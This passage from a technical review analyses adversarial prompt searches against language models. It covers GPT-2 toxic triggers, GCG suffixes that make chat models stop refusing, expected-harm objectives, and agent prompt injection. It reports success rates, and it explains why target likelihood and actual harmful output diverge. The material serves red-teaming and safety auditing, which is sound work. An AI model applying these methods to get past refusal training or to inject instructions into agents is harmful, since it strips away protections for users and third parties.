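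As a separate check, Melamed and colleagues used the optimized prompts to generate new responses from Vicuna, the chat model they had used for the search, and asked GPT-4 to rate whether each response answered the original prompt. GPT-4 gave 71 of the 100 responses the top rating. So a search on a fixed set of texts can find a prompt that reproduces the general behaviour behind them, at least when the set is a large and fair sample of that behaviour.

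None of these experiments searches for a trigger with one set of toxic sentences and tests it on another. An auditor could build such a test from GPT-2's own output. The unprompted samples of Gehman and colleagues imply that about 1.6% of short passages are toxic, so 10,000 passages would contain roughly 160 toxic ones, enough to search with half and test on the rest. These would cover only the kinds of abuse that GPT-2 writes fairly often without a prompt, so the auditor would still have to add rarer kinds by hand.

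## Whether a likelier target means more toxic samples

A trigger search maximizes the likelihood of fixed toxic sentences, but readers of GPT-2's output are affected by the share of generated texts that are toxic. These two numbers can differ by a factor of billions, and one can rise while the other falls.

### Three probabilities

For any trigger, there are three probabilities to keep apart:

- The probability of one target is the chance that GPT-2's text begins with that exact sentence.
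- The probability of any target is the chance that the text begins with one of the sentences on the list.
- The probability of toxic text is the chance that GPT-2 writes something toxic in any words at all. The sampled toxicity rate is an estimate of this.

Teacher forcing gives the exact probability of one target. Adding up these probabilities for several targets gives the probability of getting any one of them, as long as no target is the opening of a longer one. The probability of toxic text is also a sum over every toxic text GPT-2 could write, but nobody can compute it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens, and someone would have to decide which are toxic.

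Suppose the target set has thirty sentences of ten tokens each, and a search lowers the average loss from 5 to 3 nats per token. For simplicity, assume all thirty sentences have the same loss. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, so lowering a token's loss by one nat makes that token e (about 2.72) times as likely.

| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 5 nats | 3 nats |
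| Loss per target | 50 nats | 30 nats |
| Probability of one target | 1 in 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1 in 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Probability of any target | 1 in 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 3.6 × 10¹¹ |

Each target has become e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely, which would show as a large drop on a graph of the loss. But GPT-2 still generates any given target only about once in 10 trillion texts. At a hundred texts per second, it would take about 113 years, on average, to generate the first exact match to any of the thirty targets.

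### What the loss guarantees

The loss does guarantee a minimum amount of toxic text. If a text that opens with a target counts as toxic however it continues, the probability of toxic text is at least the sum of the target probabilities p₁ … pₙ. That sum is n times their average. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (this is Jensen's inequality), so

log P(toxic) ≥ log n + average of log p

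In the example, log 30 is 3.4 and the average of log p is −30, so log P(toxic) is at least −26.6, which means at least about 3 texts in a trillion will be toxic. The table shows how far the loss must fall before this lower bound is large enough to matter, again for thirty targets of ten tokens.

| Average loss per token | Typical probability of a target token | Guaranteed share of toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
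| 5 nats | 0.7% | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 3 nats | 5% | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 nats | 14% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 nat | 37% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 nats | 61% | 20% |

The loss would have to be below 0.39 nats per token to guarantee the 63% that Wallace and colleagues counted. GPT-2 would then give each correct token a probability of about 68%, which is hard to imagine for thirty different sentences.

The bound is only a minimum, so exact hits can be common even when the average loss is high. If 29 targets have a loss of 31 nats and one has a loss of 1, the average is 30, but GPT-2 writes that last target in 37% of texts. An auditor should therefore check each target's loss as well as the average. If the most likely of the thirty targets has a loss of 20 nats, exact hits make up at most 6 texts in 100 million. Any toxicity in a hundred samples must then come from other text, most plausibly text that resembles the targets.

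### How the two come apart

Let s be the share of toxic texts that are exact hits. Then

P(toxic) = P(any target) / s

Target likelihood would be a perfect guide to toxicity if s were the same for every trigger, but s cannot stay the same over a long search. GPT-2 without a trigger writes toxic text roughly 1.6% of the time, so no trigger can raise the rate by more than a factor of about 60, or 4 nats. In the example above, the targets gained 20 nats, so at least 16 must have come from the targets becoming a larger share of toxic text. For a narrower harm that GPT-2 writes once in 10,000 texts, the limit is about 9 nats, still less than half of the 20.

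Most of the useful gain probably occurs early in a search, because finding the right subject and a hostile tone raises the likelihood of both the targets and similar sentences. Later gains are more likely to come from matching the targets' exact wording.

The link between a likelier target and more toxic samples can also fail completely. In this invented case, the only target is "the earth is flat", and any flat-earth claim counts as toxic. Of two new triggers, one makes GPT-2 write like a school textbook and the other makes it rant about cover-ups.

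| What GPT-2 writes | Original trigger | Textbook trigger | Rant trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the earth is flat" | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Other flat-earth claims | 9.9% | 4% | 59.99% |
| Accurate statements about the earth | 30% | 75% | 20% |
| Anything else | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| All flat-earth claims | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Loss for the target | 6.91 | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| Share of flat-earth claims that are exact hits | 1% | 20% | 0.02% |

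The textbook trigger makes the target ten times as likely but halves the number of flat-earth claims GPT-2 generates. The rant trigger makes the target a tenth as likely, because rants rarely state things so briefly, but it increases the number of flat-earth claims sixfold. Because the search maximizes the target's likelihood, it would choose the textbook trigger.

Real searches have found triggers similar to the textbook trigger. For example, a search with targets that denied human-caused climate change found triggers that led to text accepting it. The more readable triggers of Mehrabi and colleagues may be a real counterpart to the rant trigger. They were more effective by the scores of two of three detectors, even though the readability term probably made the targets less likely.

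Both failures are less likely with thirty differently worded targets than with one, but the strength of the link between target likelihood and toxic samples has to be measured for each model and list of targets.

### Targets that top-k sampling cannot write

Wallace and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 10, which cannot produce a target if any of its tokens ranks eleventh or lower at its step, even though the target's loss is finite and may be quite low.

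For the other targets, top-k sampling raises the probability. Let Sⱼ be the total probability of the ten likeliest tokens at step j. Top-k sampling divides the target token's probability by Sⱼ, so

log P(target under top-k) = log P(target) − log S₁ − log S₂ − … − log Sₘ

Each S is at most 1, so every term subtracted is zero or negative, and the total goes up. Here are two possible triggers for "the earth is flat":

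| | Trigger with the lower loss | Trigger with the higher loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.02 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.04 |
| Rank of "flat" at the last step | 14th | 8th |
| Top-ten totals S | not needed | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 |
| Loss | 6.73 | 7.82 |
| Exact hits under plain sampling | 1 in 830 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Exact hits with k = 10 | none | 1 in 540 |

All four tokens are in the top ten after the higher-loss trigger. The search would pick the lower-loss trigger, after which GPT-2 can never generate the sentence.

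A token is certain to be in the top ten only if its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%, since eleven tokens cannot all be that likely. This means a loss below 2.4 nats. In the earlier example, the loss is 3 nats per token, so the typical target token is not certain to be in the top ten, and any of the tokens in a ten-token target could fall outside it. An auditor who cares about exact hits should record each target token's rank along with its probability, which takes no extra runs of the model.

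The sampling cutoff affects text similar to the targets less than the exact targets. If it prevents GPT-2 from writing "flat" after "the earth is", the model may still be able to write "a disc", and the sampled toxicity rate counts either completion. In principle, a trigger could produce toxic text most of the time even if none of the target sentences could be sampled.

### When greedy decoding must write the target

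Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with k = 1, so GPT-2 writes a given target either every time or never. If the target's probability is above one half, it writes it every time. The proof is short:

1. The target's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and none of these exceeds 1. So each token probability is at least as large as the product, and therefore above one half.
2. At each step, all the other tokens share what is left, which is less than one half. The target's token is therefore the most probable.
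3. Greedy decoding picks the first target token. With that token in place it picks the second, and so on to the end.

Jones and colleagues used this guarantee to justify the objective of their ARCA search. Greedy decoding has no useful gradient, so they instead maximized the log-probability of the chosen text, because greedy decoding must produce that text once its log-probability is high enough.

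A probability above one half is a demanding standard, since it requires a loss below 0.69 nats for the whole sentence, or 0.07 per token for a ten-token target. In practice, Jones and colleagues often saw exact matches at much lower probabilities, because greedy decoding only requires each target token to be more likely than any alternative at that step. The phrase "the day when we", from the first example of token probabilities, has a probability of only 0.037% after "Today is", yet greedy decoding always produces it.

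Below one half, a more likely target may be one that greedy decoding no longer writes. Take the two-token target "flat earth":

| | Trigger found first | Trigger found later |
|---|---|---|
| "flat" | 0.4 (next best 0.3) | 0.9 |
| "earth" after "flat" | 0.4 (next best 0.3) | 0.45 ("tyre" has 0.5) |
| Probability of the target | 0.16 | 0.405 |
| Greedy output | "flat earth" | "flat tyre" |

An exact match is also a narrow test of harm, because it misses toxic completions that are worded differently. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completed with two-token toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3, a larger successor. GPT-3's completion began with the same token as GPT-2's for half of the prompts and was toxic for a fifth. Some of its completions expressed much the same insult in other words.

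### "Sample hits" without samples

He and Glass ran into the gap between likelihood and output in 2018. They had found no input that made their technical-support models write a malicious reply under greedy decoding, so they asked whether the models might write one when sampled. But they answered the question by scoring the replies and not by drawing any. Their paper defines three kinds of success, or "hit", for a target reply:

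- A greedy hit is an input after which greedy decoding writes the target exactly.
- An average sample hit is an input after which the target's average log-probability per word is above a threshold. The threshold is the average that the same model gives to real replies in its test data.
- A minimum sample hit requires every single word of the target to be above that threshold.

He and Glass added the stricter minimum test because a long reply made mostly of common words can have a high average likelihood even if the offensive part is very unlikely.

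They trained models on three collections of dialogue: technical-support chats, recorded telephone conversations, and film subtitles. They tried two model designs on each, and the table gives results for the one that can look back at every word of the input. The last column includes only average sample hits whose input read about as naturally as real dialogue.

| Training data | Greedy hit | Minimum sample hit | Average sample hit | Average sample hit, natural input |
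|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support | 0% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Telephone conversations | 0% | 0.1% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Film subtitles | 6.6% | 29.4% | 73.5% | 60.8% |

These percentages are shares of the 1,000 malicious targets. He and Glass also tried 500 random strings of common words and got no hits of any kind on any model, so the search could not make arbitrary text likely. They then tried a third list, of harmless replies that the models were known to produce, and the search found minimum sample hits for at least 99.4% of these in the telephone and film models. The 0.1% for malicious replies in the telephone model is therefore probably due to the model rather than a weak search.

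Film dialogue contains many threats and insults, which explains the film model's greedy hits. The support chats don't, but people in them often talk about "killing" processes, meaning stopping programs. He and Glass think this is why the support-chat model gave a high probability to a death threat. If so, it would be a natural case of the textbook trigger, because an input about stopping a program makes the threat likelier, but most sampled replies would presumably be about stopping programs.

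A sample hit is also much rarer in practice than its name suggests. The threshold for the support model was −3.93 per word, and the marker that ends a reply counts as a word. A malicious reply exactly at the threshold would have these probabilities:

| Length of the reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2 words | 1 in 130,000 |
| 5 words | 1 in 17 billion |
| 7 words | 1 in 45 trillion |

An ordinary reply of the same length is typically just as improbable, so He and Glass were right that the model gives some malicious sentences as much probability as polite ones. But there are vastly more ordinary replies than malicious ones, so malicious replies as a whole could still be extremely rare. The hit rates are compatible with this, but also with malicious replies being fairly common, if the model spreads its probability over thousands of insults that are not on the list.

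When He and Glass lowered the threshold by log 2, which lets each word be half as likely, average sample hits rose to 79.2% for the support model and 45% for the telephone model. They drew the alarming conclusion that if a proper reply of L words takes T samples to get, a malicious one takes about T × 2^L. This holds only if T is the number of samples needed for one particular proper reply. For a reply of five words and an end marker, T is about 17 billion, and the malicious reply would take 64 times as many. If T were the number of samples needed for any proper reply, it would be close to 1, and the formula would imply a malicious reply within about 64 samples, which the experiment does not support.

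### Measuring the link

To find out how well target likelihood predicts toxicity, a researcher can record both throughout a search. Ten passes over the six positions yield up to 60 triggers with gradually falling losses. For each of them, the researcher would:

1. Save the loss of every target, and the rank of every target token.
2. Draw a fixed number of texts with the decoding method that users will have.
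3. Have people label the texts without knowing which trigger produced them.
4. Count toxic texts and exact hits separately.

Plotting the logarithm of the toxicity rate against the average log-likelihood of the targets would show where the two rise together and where toxicity levels off. Triggers from the same run share most of their tokens, so the researcher would need several runs from different starting points, along with some random triggers for comparison. If ranking the triggers by loss gives roughly the same order as ranking them by toxicity, the loss is a good enough guide for choosing among them, even if the targets' probability and the toxicity rate differ by many orders of magnitude.

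The number of texts per trigger matters most early in the search, when toxic output is still rare. For a small toxicity rate r estimated from n texts, the relative standard error is roughly 1/√(nr). Estimating GPT-2's 1.6% rate with a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 6,000 texts. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a trigger with a 1% rate and one with a 2% rate requires about 2,300 texts per trigger.

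A count of zero still sets an upper limit. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent texts are all harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

95% upper limit = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Texts drawn, none of them toxic | 95% upper limit on the toxicity rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
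| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A hundred clean texts are weak evidence about GPT-2, because at its ordinary toxicity rate of 1.6%, about one in five batches of that size would contain no toxic text.

Sampling takes so much more work than scoring that researchers still use fixed sentences as a substitute. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict how often a model would fail in wide use by testing it on far fewer queries. They defined a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. In most of their experiments, they replaced this with quantities that need no sampling, such as the probability of one specific harmful answer. They acknowledge that the probability of that answer may not reflect how often the model would give useful harmful instructions.

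### Estimating rates too low to sample

When the event is very rare, ordinary sampling returns zero almost every time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a zero count can't separate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Most methods that can do better use importance sampling. The researcher draws texts from an altered model that writes the rare output often, then corrects for the alteration by giving each text y the weight

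w(y) = (probability of y under the original model) / (probability of y under the altered model)

The estimate is the total weight of the texts that show the rare event, divided by the number of texts drawn. On average it equals the true probability, provided the altered model can generate every text showing the event that the original can.

Suppose GPT-2 can make only two flat-earth claims, with probabilities of 1 and 9 in a million, so that it makes one in every 100,000 texts on average. The table compares two altered models.

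| | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the rarer claim | 20% | 50% |
| Weight of the rarer claim | 0.000005 | 0.000002 |
| Writes the commoner claim | 30% | 0.0001% |
| Weight of the commoner claim | 0.00003 | 9 |
| Usual estimate from 1,000 texts | close to 1 in 100,000 | close to 1 in a million |

The lopsided model produces flat-earth claims as often as the balanced one, but its estimate is usually ten times too low. The samples don't reveal the error, because the more common claim never appears in 999 runs out of 1,000. When it does appear, its weight of 9 makes the estimate about 900 times too high.

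Measuring toxicity with a fixed target set can be misleading. A model altered to write thirty particular sentences would give a very accurate estimate of how often GPT-2 writes those thirty, but teacher forcing already gives that figure exactly, and the altered model could miss nearly all other toxic text.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful reply. They criticize the earlier forecasting work for using the probability of a fixed answer instead. They shift the model's internal activations in a direction associated with unsafe replies, and a separate model judges whether each reply is harmful. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get similar estimates, and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. They tested chat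 models and found that many requests with a harmless greedy reply had at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples.

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, using the smallest GPT-2 and a newer model with about 2.6 billion parameters. They kept the input fixed and trained a copy of the model to write the rare event more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. After training, estimates from 128 texts each were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average, in 95% of repeated runs. These estimates are crude, but ordinary sampling with 128 texts would return zero.

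Their method defines the event with a yes-or-no test and guides training with a separate, differentiable score. The score may reward some harmless text, because the test later removes it, but it must not miss a large part of the event, because the penalty cannot bring back text that the score never led the copy to write. Thirty racist sentences are therefore a risky guide to toxic text in general. They would work better if the copy also learned to write other kinds of abuse, which the researcher would have to check.

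A related problem is to estimate how often random inputs make a model produce a given output. Wu and Hilton studied this for small language models that always choose the most probable next token. They chose output tokens that appeared for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that produce the token, so it is at least as hard as an attacker's search. They also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, which does not require finding any inputs that produce the token.

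Wu and Hilton corrected every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true values. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real auditor would not have those values. Without the correction, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the best of the earlier extrapolation methods tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million event can be six one-in-ten steps in a row. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which kind of error is worse depends on the auditor, because an overestimate causes a false alarm, while a false zero could let a dangerous model through.

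These methods are unnecessary for a trigger as strong as the 2019 one, where a hundred texts are plenty. They become useful when the kind of abuse is rare, or early in a search, when the trigger does not yet work. If the rate is 1 in 10 million, for instance, measuring it to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about a billion texts per trigger.

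## What chat models show about fixed targets

Since GPT-2, developers have trained most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Attackers now mainly have to overcome that refusal, so they usually target the opening of a helpful reply instead of a complete toxic sentence. Researchers have tested this kind of fixed target much more thoroughly than the thirty racist sentences, and have compared it with objectives that score whatever the model writes.

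### From toxic sentences to compliant openings

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the opening of a compliant reply the standard target. Suppose a model has been trained to refuse requests such as writing an essay that argues the earth is flat. The search looks for tokens that, when added to the request, make the reply likely to begin "Sure, here is an essay arguing that the earth is flat". The loss is still the negative log-probability of the target, but the target includes only this opening and none of the essay.

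They gave two reasons for not using a complete harmful answer as the target. First, a request has many possible answers, and the model may give others a higher probability than the one the attacker wrote. Second, a complete answer fits only one request, and they wanted a universal suffix, a single set of added tokens that works on any request. They hoped that once the model began to comply, it would continue.

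A target of just "Sure" would be easier to reach, but the search might then find tokens that mean something like "never mind, tell me a joke", which make "Sure" likely but cancel the harmful request. A target that also repeats the request reduces this problem.

On the 2023 models, the rest of the reply usually did follow. Zou and colleagues counted a success if the reply was a reasonable attempt at the task. A suffix found with 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new ones for Vicuna-7B and 84 of 100 for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

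On Llama 2, the shared suffix also worked on 88% of the 25 requests used to find it, while suffixes found for one request at a time worked on 56%. One plausible reason is that a search that tries to make 25 openings more likely gains less from quirks in the wording of any one of them. But the two searches differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that larger target sets are better.

A lower loss did not always mean a better attack. In one search, the loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. The suffix's success on closed models not used in the search rose during the first half, then declined while the loss was still falling. Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffix was overfitting to the models used in the search.

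### Exact harmful strings

The same paper includes a task much closer to the 2019 attack. Zou and colleagues compiled 500 harmful strings, which averaged 16 tokens and included profanity, threats, misinformation and discrimination. They searched for a separate prompt for each of the first 100 strings and counted a success only when the model output the exact string.

| Search method | Vicuna-7B, exact hits | Vicuna-7B, loss | Llama 2, exact hits | Llama 2, loss |
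|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

The loss is presumably averaged per token, so a 16-token string with a loss of 0.1 has a probability of about 20%, and one with a loss of 0.5 about 1 in 3,000. Across both models, a lower average loss always went with at least as many exact hits. Target likelihood predicts success well here because success means that the model writes the exact target.

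The 88% success rate shows that prompts could still make Vicuna produce harmful strings despite its training, although ARCA and GBDA had mostly failed against it in tests by Carlini and colleagues. This rate cannot be compared with ARCA's success rate on GPT-2, because prompts in that experiment could not share tokens with the target.

### Scoring the whole reply

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a chat model from Google, that reached its target without doing any harm. The search made the target opening more than 60% likely, but the model completed the reply harmlessly, in a way they describe as almost mocking the attacker. The chance of a harmful reply has two parts:

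P(harmful) = P(opening) × P(harmful | opening) + P(other opening) × P(harmful | other opening)

A search for a fixed opening is designed to raise only P(opening). In the Gemma case, P(opening) was high but the model did not continue harmfully. The second part of the sum can matter too, since some of the successful attacks that Geisler and colleagues publish led to replies that began with a refusal but then gave the answer.

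Their alternative is to maximize expected harm, which is the average harm score of the model's own replies:

H(x) = Σ P(y | x) × h(y)

The sum runs over every possible reply y to the input x, and h(y) is a score between 0 and 1 that another language model, the judge, gives the reply. If this score is an accurate probability that the reply is harmful, H(x) is the probability of getting a harmful reply. For GPT-2 and toxic text, the sampled toxicity rate would be an estimate of H(x).

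Nobody can add up every reply, but a program can estimate the gradient from samples. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P,

gradient of H = Σ P(y | x) × h(y) × gradient of log P(y | x)

The program samples some replies, has the judge score them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. In practice, it first subtracts the average score of the other replies from each score, which lowers the probability of replies that are less harmful than average.

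A fixed target is a special case of this. If the program always draws the same reply y*, whatever the model would write, and always scores it 1, the sum has only one term, the gradient of log P(y* | x). This is the gradient of the usual loss with the sign reversed. The thirty sentences from 2019 correspond to drawing thirty texts equally often and giving each a score of 1.

Geisler and colleagues kept GCG as the search method and changed the objective. They tested 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and judged the greedy reply to each.

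| Model | Success with a fixed opening | Success with expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

Circuit breakers are a defence that further trains the model to withstand harmful requests. The paper's headline figure for this defended model is a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 23% is a fairer comparison with the 2%. For the 50% test, Geisler and colleagues replaced the standard opening with harmful replies from earlier successful attacks on the undefended model, and they counted only requests for which they had such replies.

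The same judge guided the search and determined which attacks had succeeded, so some of the improvement may come from replies that it wrongly classified as successes. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of replies.

The practical method still includes the fixed opening among the replies it scores. On Llama 3 8B, scoring one randomly sampled reply alongside the opening raised the success rate only from 35% to 36%. Adding the most likely harmful reply the model had written so far raised it to 56%, and also adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%. Most of the gain came from using the model's own replies as targets.

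In one closely tracked run, the fixed opening helped the search get started. The opening became more likely at first, then less likely after the greedy reply had turned harmful. Randomly sampled replies became more harmful while the opening's likelihood fell.

### Fewer refusals, but no worse replies

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found little sign that an objective that scores harm produces more harmful replies than a fixed opening does. It should produce more if fixed openings are a poor target because they reward compliance rather than harm. They attacked four open models, sampled many replies at every stage of each search, and scored them with a judge called StrongREJECT. The scores fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant replies that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful replies.

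The share of harmful replies is therefore a product:

P(harmful) = P(no refusal) × P(harmful | no refusal)

With a fixed opening, GCG raised the first factor. The second stayed almost constant on three of the four models and changed noticeably only on a version of Llama 2 with additional safety training. Beyer and colleagues first attributed this to the fixed opening, which does not steer the search toward harmful replies over useless ones, but the expected-harm objective showed the same pattern. They then suspected that the cause was using different judges for the search and the evaluation, but a rerun with StrongREJECT in both roles gave similar results. They leave the cause unexplained.

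Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. If a model refuses 95% of the time and half its other replies are harmful, eliminating refusals could make harmful replies twenty times as common, while making every compliant reply harmful could only double them. So even when the objective rewards harm, a search would gain most by removing refusals first.

The advantage of expected harm was also smaller in these tests. The table shows how often a single reply was harmful, over 100 requests:

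| Model | Fixed opening | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 6% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 4% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows could easily be due to chance. These tests suggest that the doubling on Llama 3 8B does not hold everywhere, but they do not refute it, because they used mostly different models, a shorter search and a stricter judge than the earlier tests. The percentages are probably too high for both objectives. When two people checked 400 replies that StrongREJECT had rated harmful, they agreed that only 54% to 59% were harmful, depending on how the replies had been selected.

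Beyer and colleagues also tried an objective that rewards making the first token of the reply less predictable, with no target or judge. With 50 sampled replies per request, this produced at least one harmful reply for 84% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 79% for the fixed opening. With only one reply per request, it did worse than the fixed opening. So a fixed opening may work on chat models largely by displacing the refusal, and many other openings might work equally well.

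Llama 3.1 could write harmful replies without an attack. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies to each unmodified request, the judge rated at least one reply harmful for 61% of the requests.

### Openings that suit some models and not others

An auditor who uses the same opening on every model may be measuring how natural the phrase is for each one. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate language model safety. They took a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and computed the loss for a reply beginning "Sure, here's a blog post that explains", followed by the rest of the request.

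The losses differed widely between models, which suggests that the opening was not equally natural for all of them. Many of the safety-focused models had extremely high losses. Beyer and colleagues think the likely cause is safety training on data with similar openings. Because the request was harmless, a high loss here is weak evidence about whether the model would help with a harmful one.

Suppose one model gives the opening a probability of 20% after a harmless request and another gives it one in a million. The opening's log-probability is initially about 12 nats lower on the second model, even if both models are equally likely to comply in their own words. A search for a trigger that produces the standard opening will probably fail more often on the second model, and the auditor may conclude that the second model is more robust.

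The model with circuit breakers seems to be a real example. Geisler and colleagues raised the fixed-target attack's success rate from 2% to 14% by using openings chosen to suit the model. Beyer and colleagues give another example, R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. It also resists other attacks that aim for the same openings, but it remains vulnerable to an attack that relies much less on the target and uses a second language model to rewrite the request.

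An attack's success rate can depend on a single token in the target. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token that does not appear in the text. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of the target, GCG broke the model on 63% of requests, compared with 91% when they included it.

A fixed target can also fail to match the request. HarmBench pairs a request for a romance-scam script with a target opening for a technical-support scam script. In an example from the sampling experiments of Beyer and colleagues, the attack with this target made Llama 3.1 offer the technical-support script, while the attack with no target produced the requested romance scam.

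An auditor can check for this bias with little compute by measuring the loss of the planned opening after a few harmless requests. If the loss is much higher on one model than on the others, that model needs a different opening before anyone compares success rates.

### Expected harm as a likelihood

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, show that maximizing expected harm is itself a way of maximizing the likelihood of targets, provided that the targets keep changing. They define a distribution π that gives each reply a weight according to both its probability and its harm:

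π(y) = P(y | x) × h(y) / H(x)

Dividing the earlier gradient formula by H(x) gives

gradient of log H = Σ π(y) × gradient of log P(y | x)

The right-hand side is the gradient a target search would use if it drew its targets from π. So raising the likelihood of targets raises expected harm, as long as the targets are the harmful texts the model would currently write, in the proportions given by π.

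Here is what this means for GPT-2 if any flat-earth claim has a harm score of 1 and the target set contains two sentences:

| What GPT-2 writes | Probability | Weight in π | Weight in the target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the earth is flat" | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| "the globe is a hoax" | 0.4% | 8% | 50% |
| Other flat-earth claims | 4.5% | 90% | 0% |
| Everything else | 95% | 0% | 0% |

The two targets together have only 10% of the weight in π, and for longer sentences the share would be close to zero.

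The identity holds only for the current input. Changing the trigger changes the probabilities of GPT-2's texts, and therefore π. A list that represented π well at the start of a search could represent it badly by the end.

In practice, it is hard to draw samples from π when the model almost never writes anything harmful. Xu and colleagues work around this by inserting a preset string into text that the model has written. They tested the method on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The preset string named the tool or product that the attacker wanted the agent to choose.

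On AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks, their method succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in 75% of cases, compared with 38% for GCG with a fixed opening and 51% for expected harm. On InjecAgent, where the attack is hidden in material the agent reads, their method succeeded in 49% of cases, compared with 30% for GCG and 47% for expected harm. Success on AgentHarm rose from 57% when the method used one of the model's own outputs per step to 75% when it used three.

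In theory, the paper narrows the gap between the two objectives by reducing their difference to the choice of targets. Its experiments narrow the gap less, because an agent that names the attacker's chosen tool has already done much of what the attacker wants. The likelihood of that string is therefore close to the likelihood of harm, whereas no single string tracks toxicity that closely.

### What carries over to GPT-2

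GPT-2 doesn't refuse requests, so a trigger can only work by changing what the model writes about and how. In the chat experiments, the user's request already specified the harmful content, and optimization mostly removed refusals. That finding and the success rates therefore don't apply to GPT-2.

A base model has no close equivalent of a compliant opening either. The nearest would be the first few words of a toxic sentence, in the hope that GPT-2 would continue with more toxic text. That would probably help, since GPT-2 wrote toxic text more often when prompted with the toxic half-sentences of Gehman and colleagues than with the harmless ones.

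The problem of unnatural targets also applies to GPT-2. It might give the sentiments in the thirty racist sentences a much higher probability if they were written like forum comments, so a search could fail because of the phrasing. GPT-2 also has a similar whitespace problem, because its vocabulary often has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. A target that starts with the wrong token could look much less likely than it should.

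The identity that Xu and colleagues prove does not depend on refusal training, so it applies to GPT-2 unchanged. Drawing from π should be easier with GPT-2, at least for general toxicity, because GPT-2 writes some toxic text without a trigger. A program could use such passages as targets and replace them with new ones as the trigger changed. For a narrower kind of harmful text that GPT-2 rarely writes, the search would still need hand-written sentences to start.
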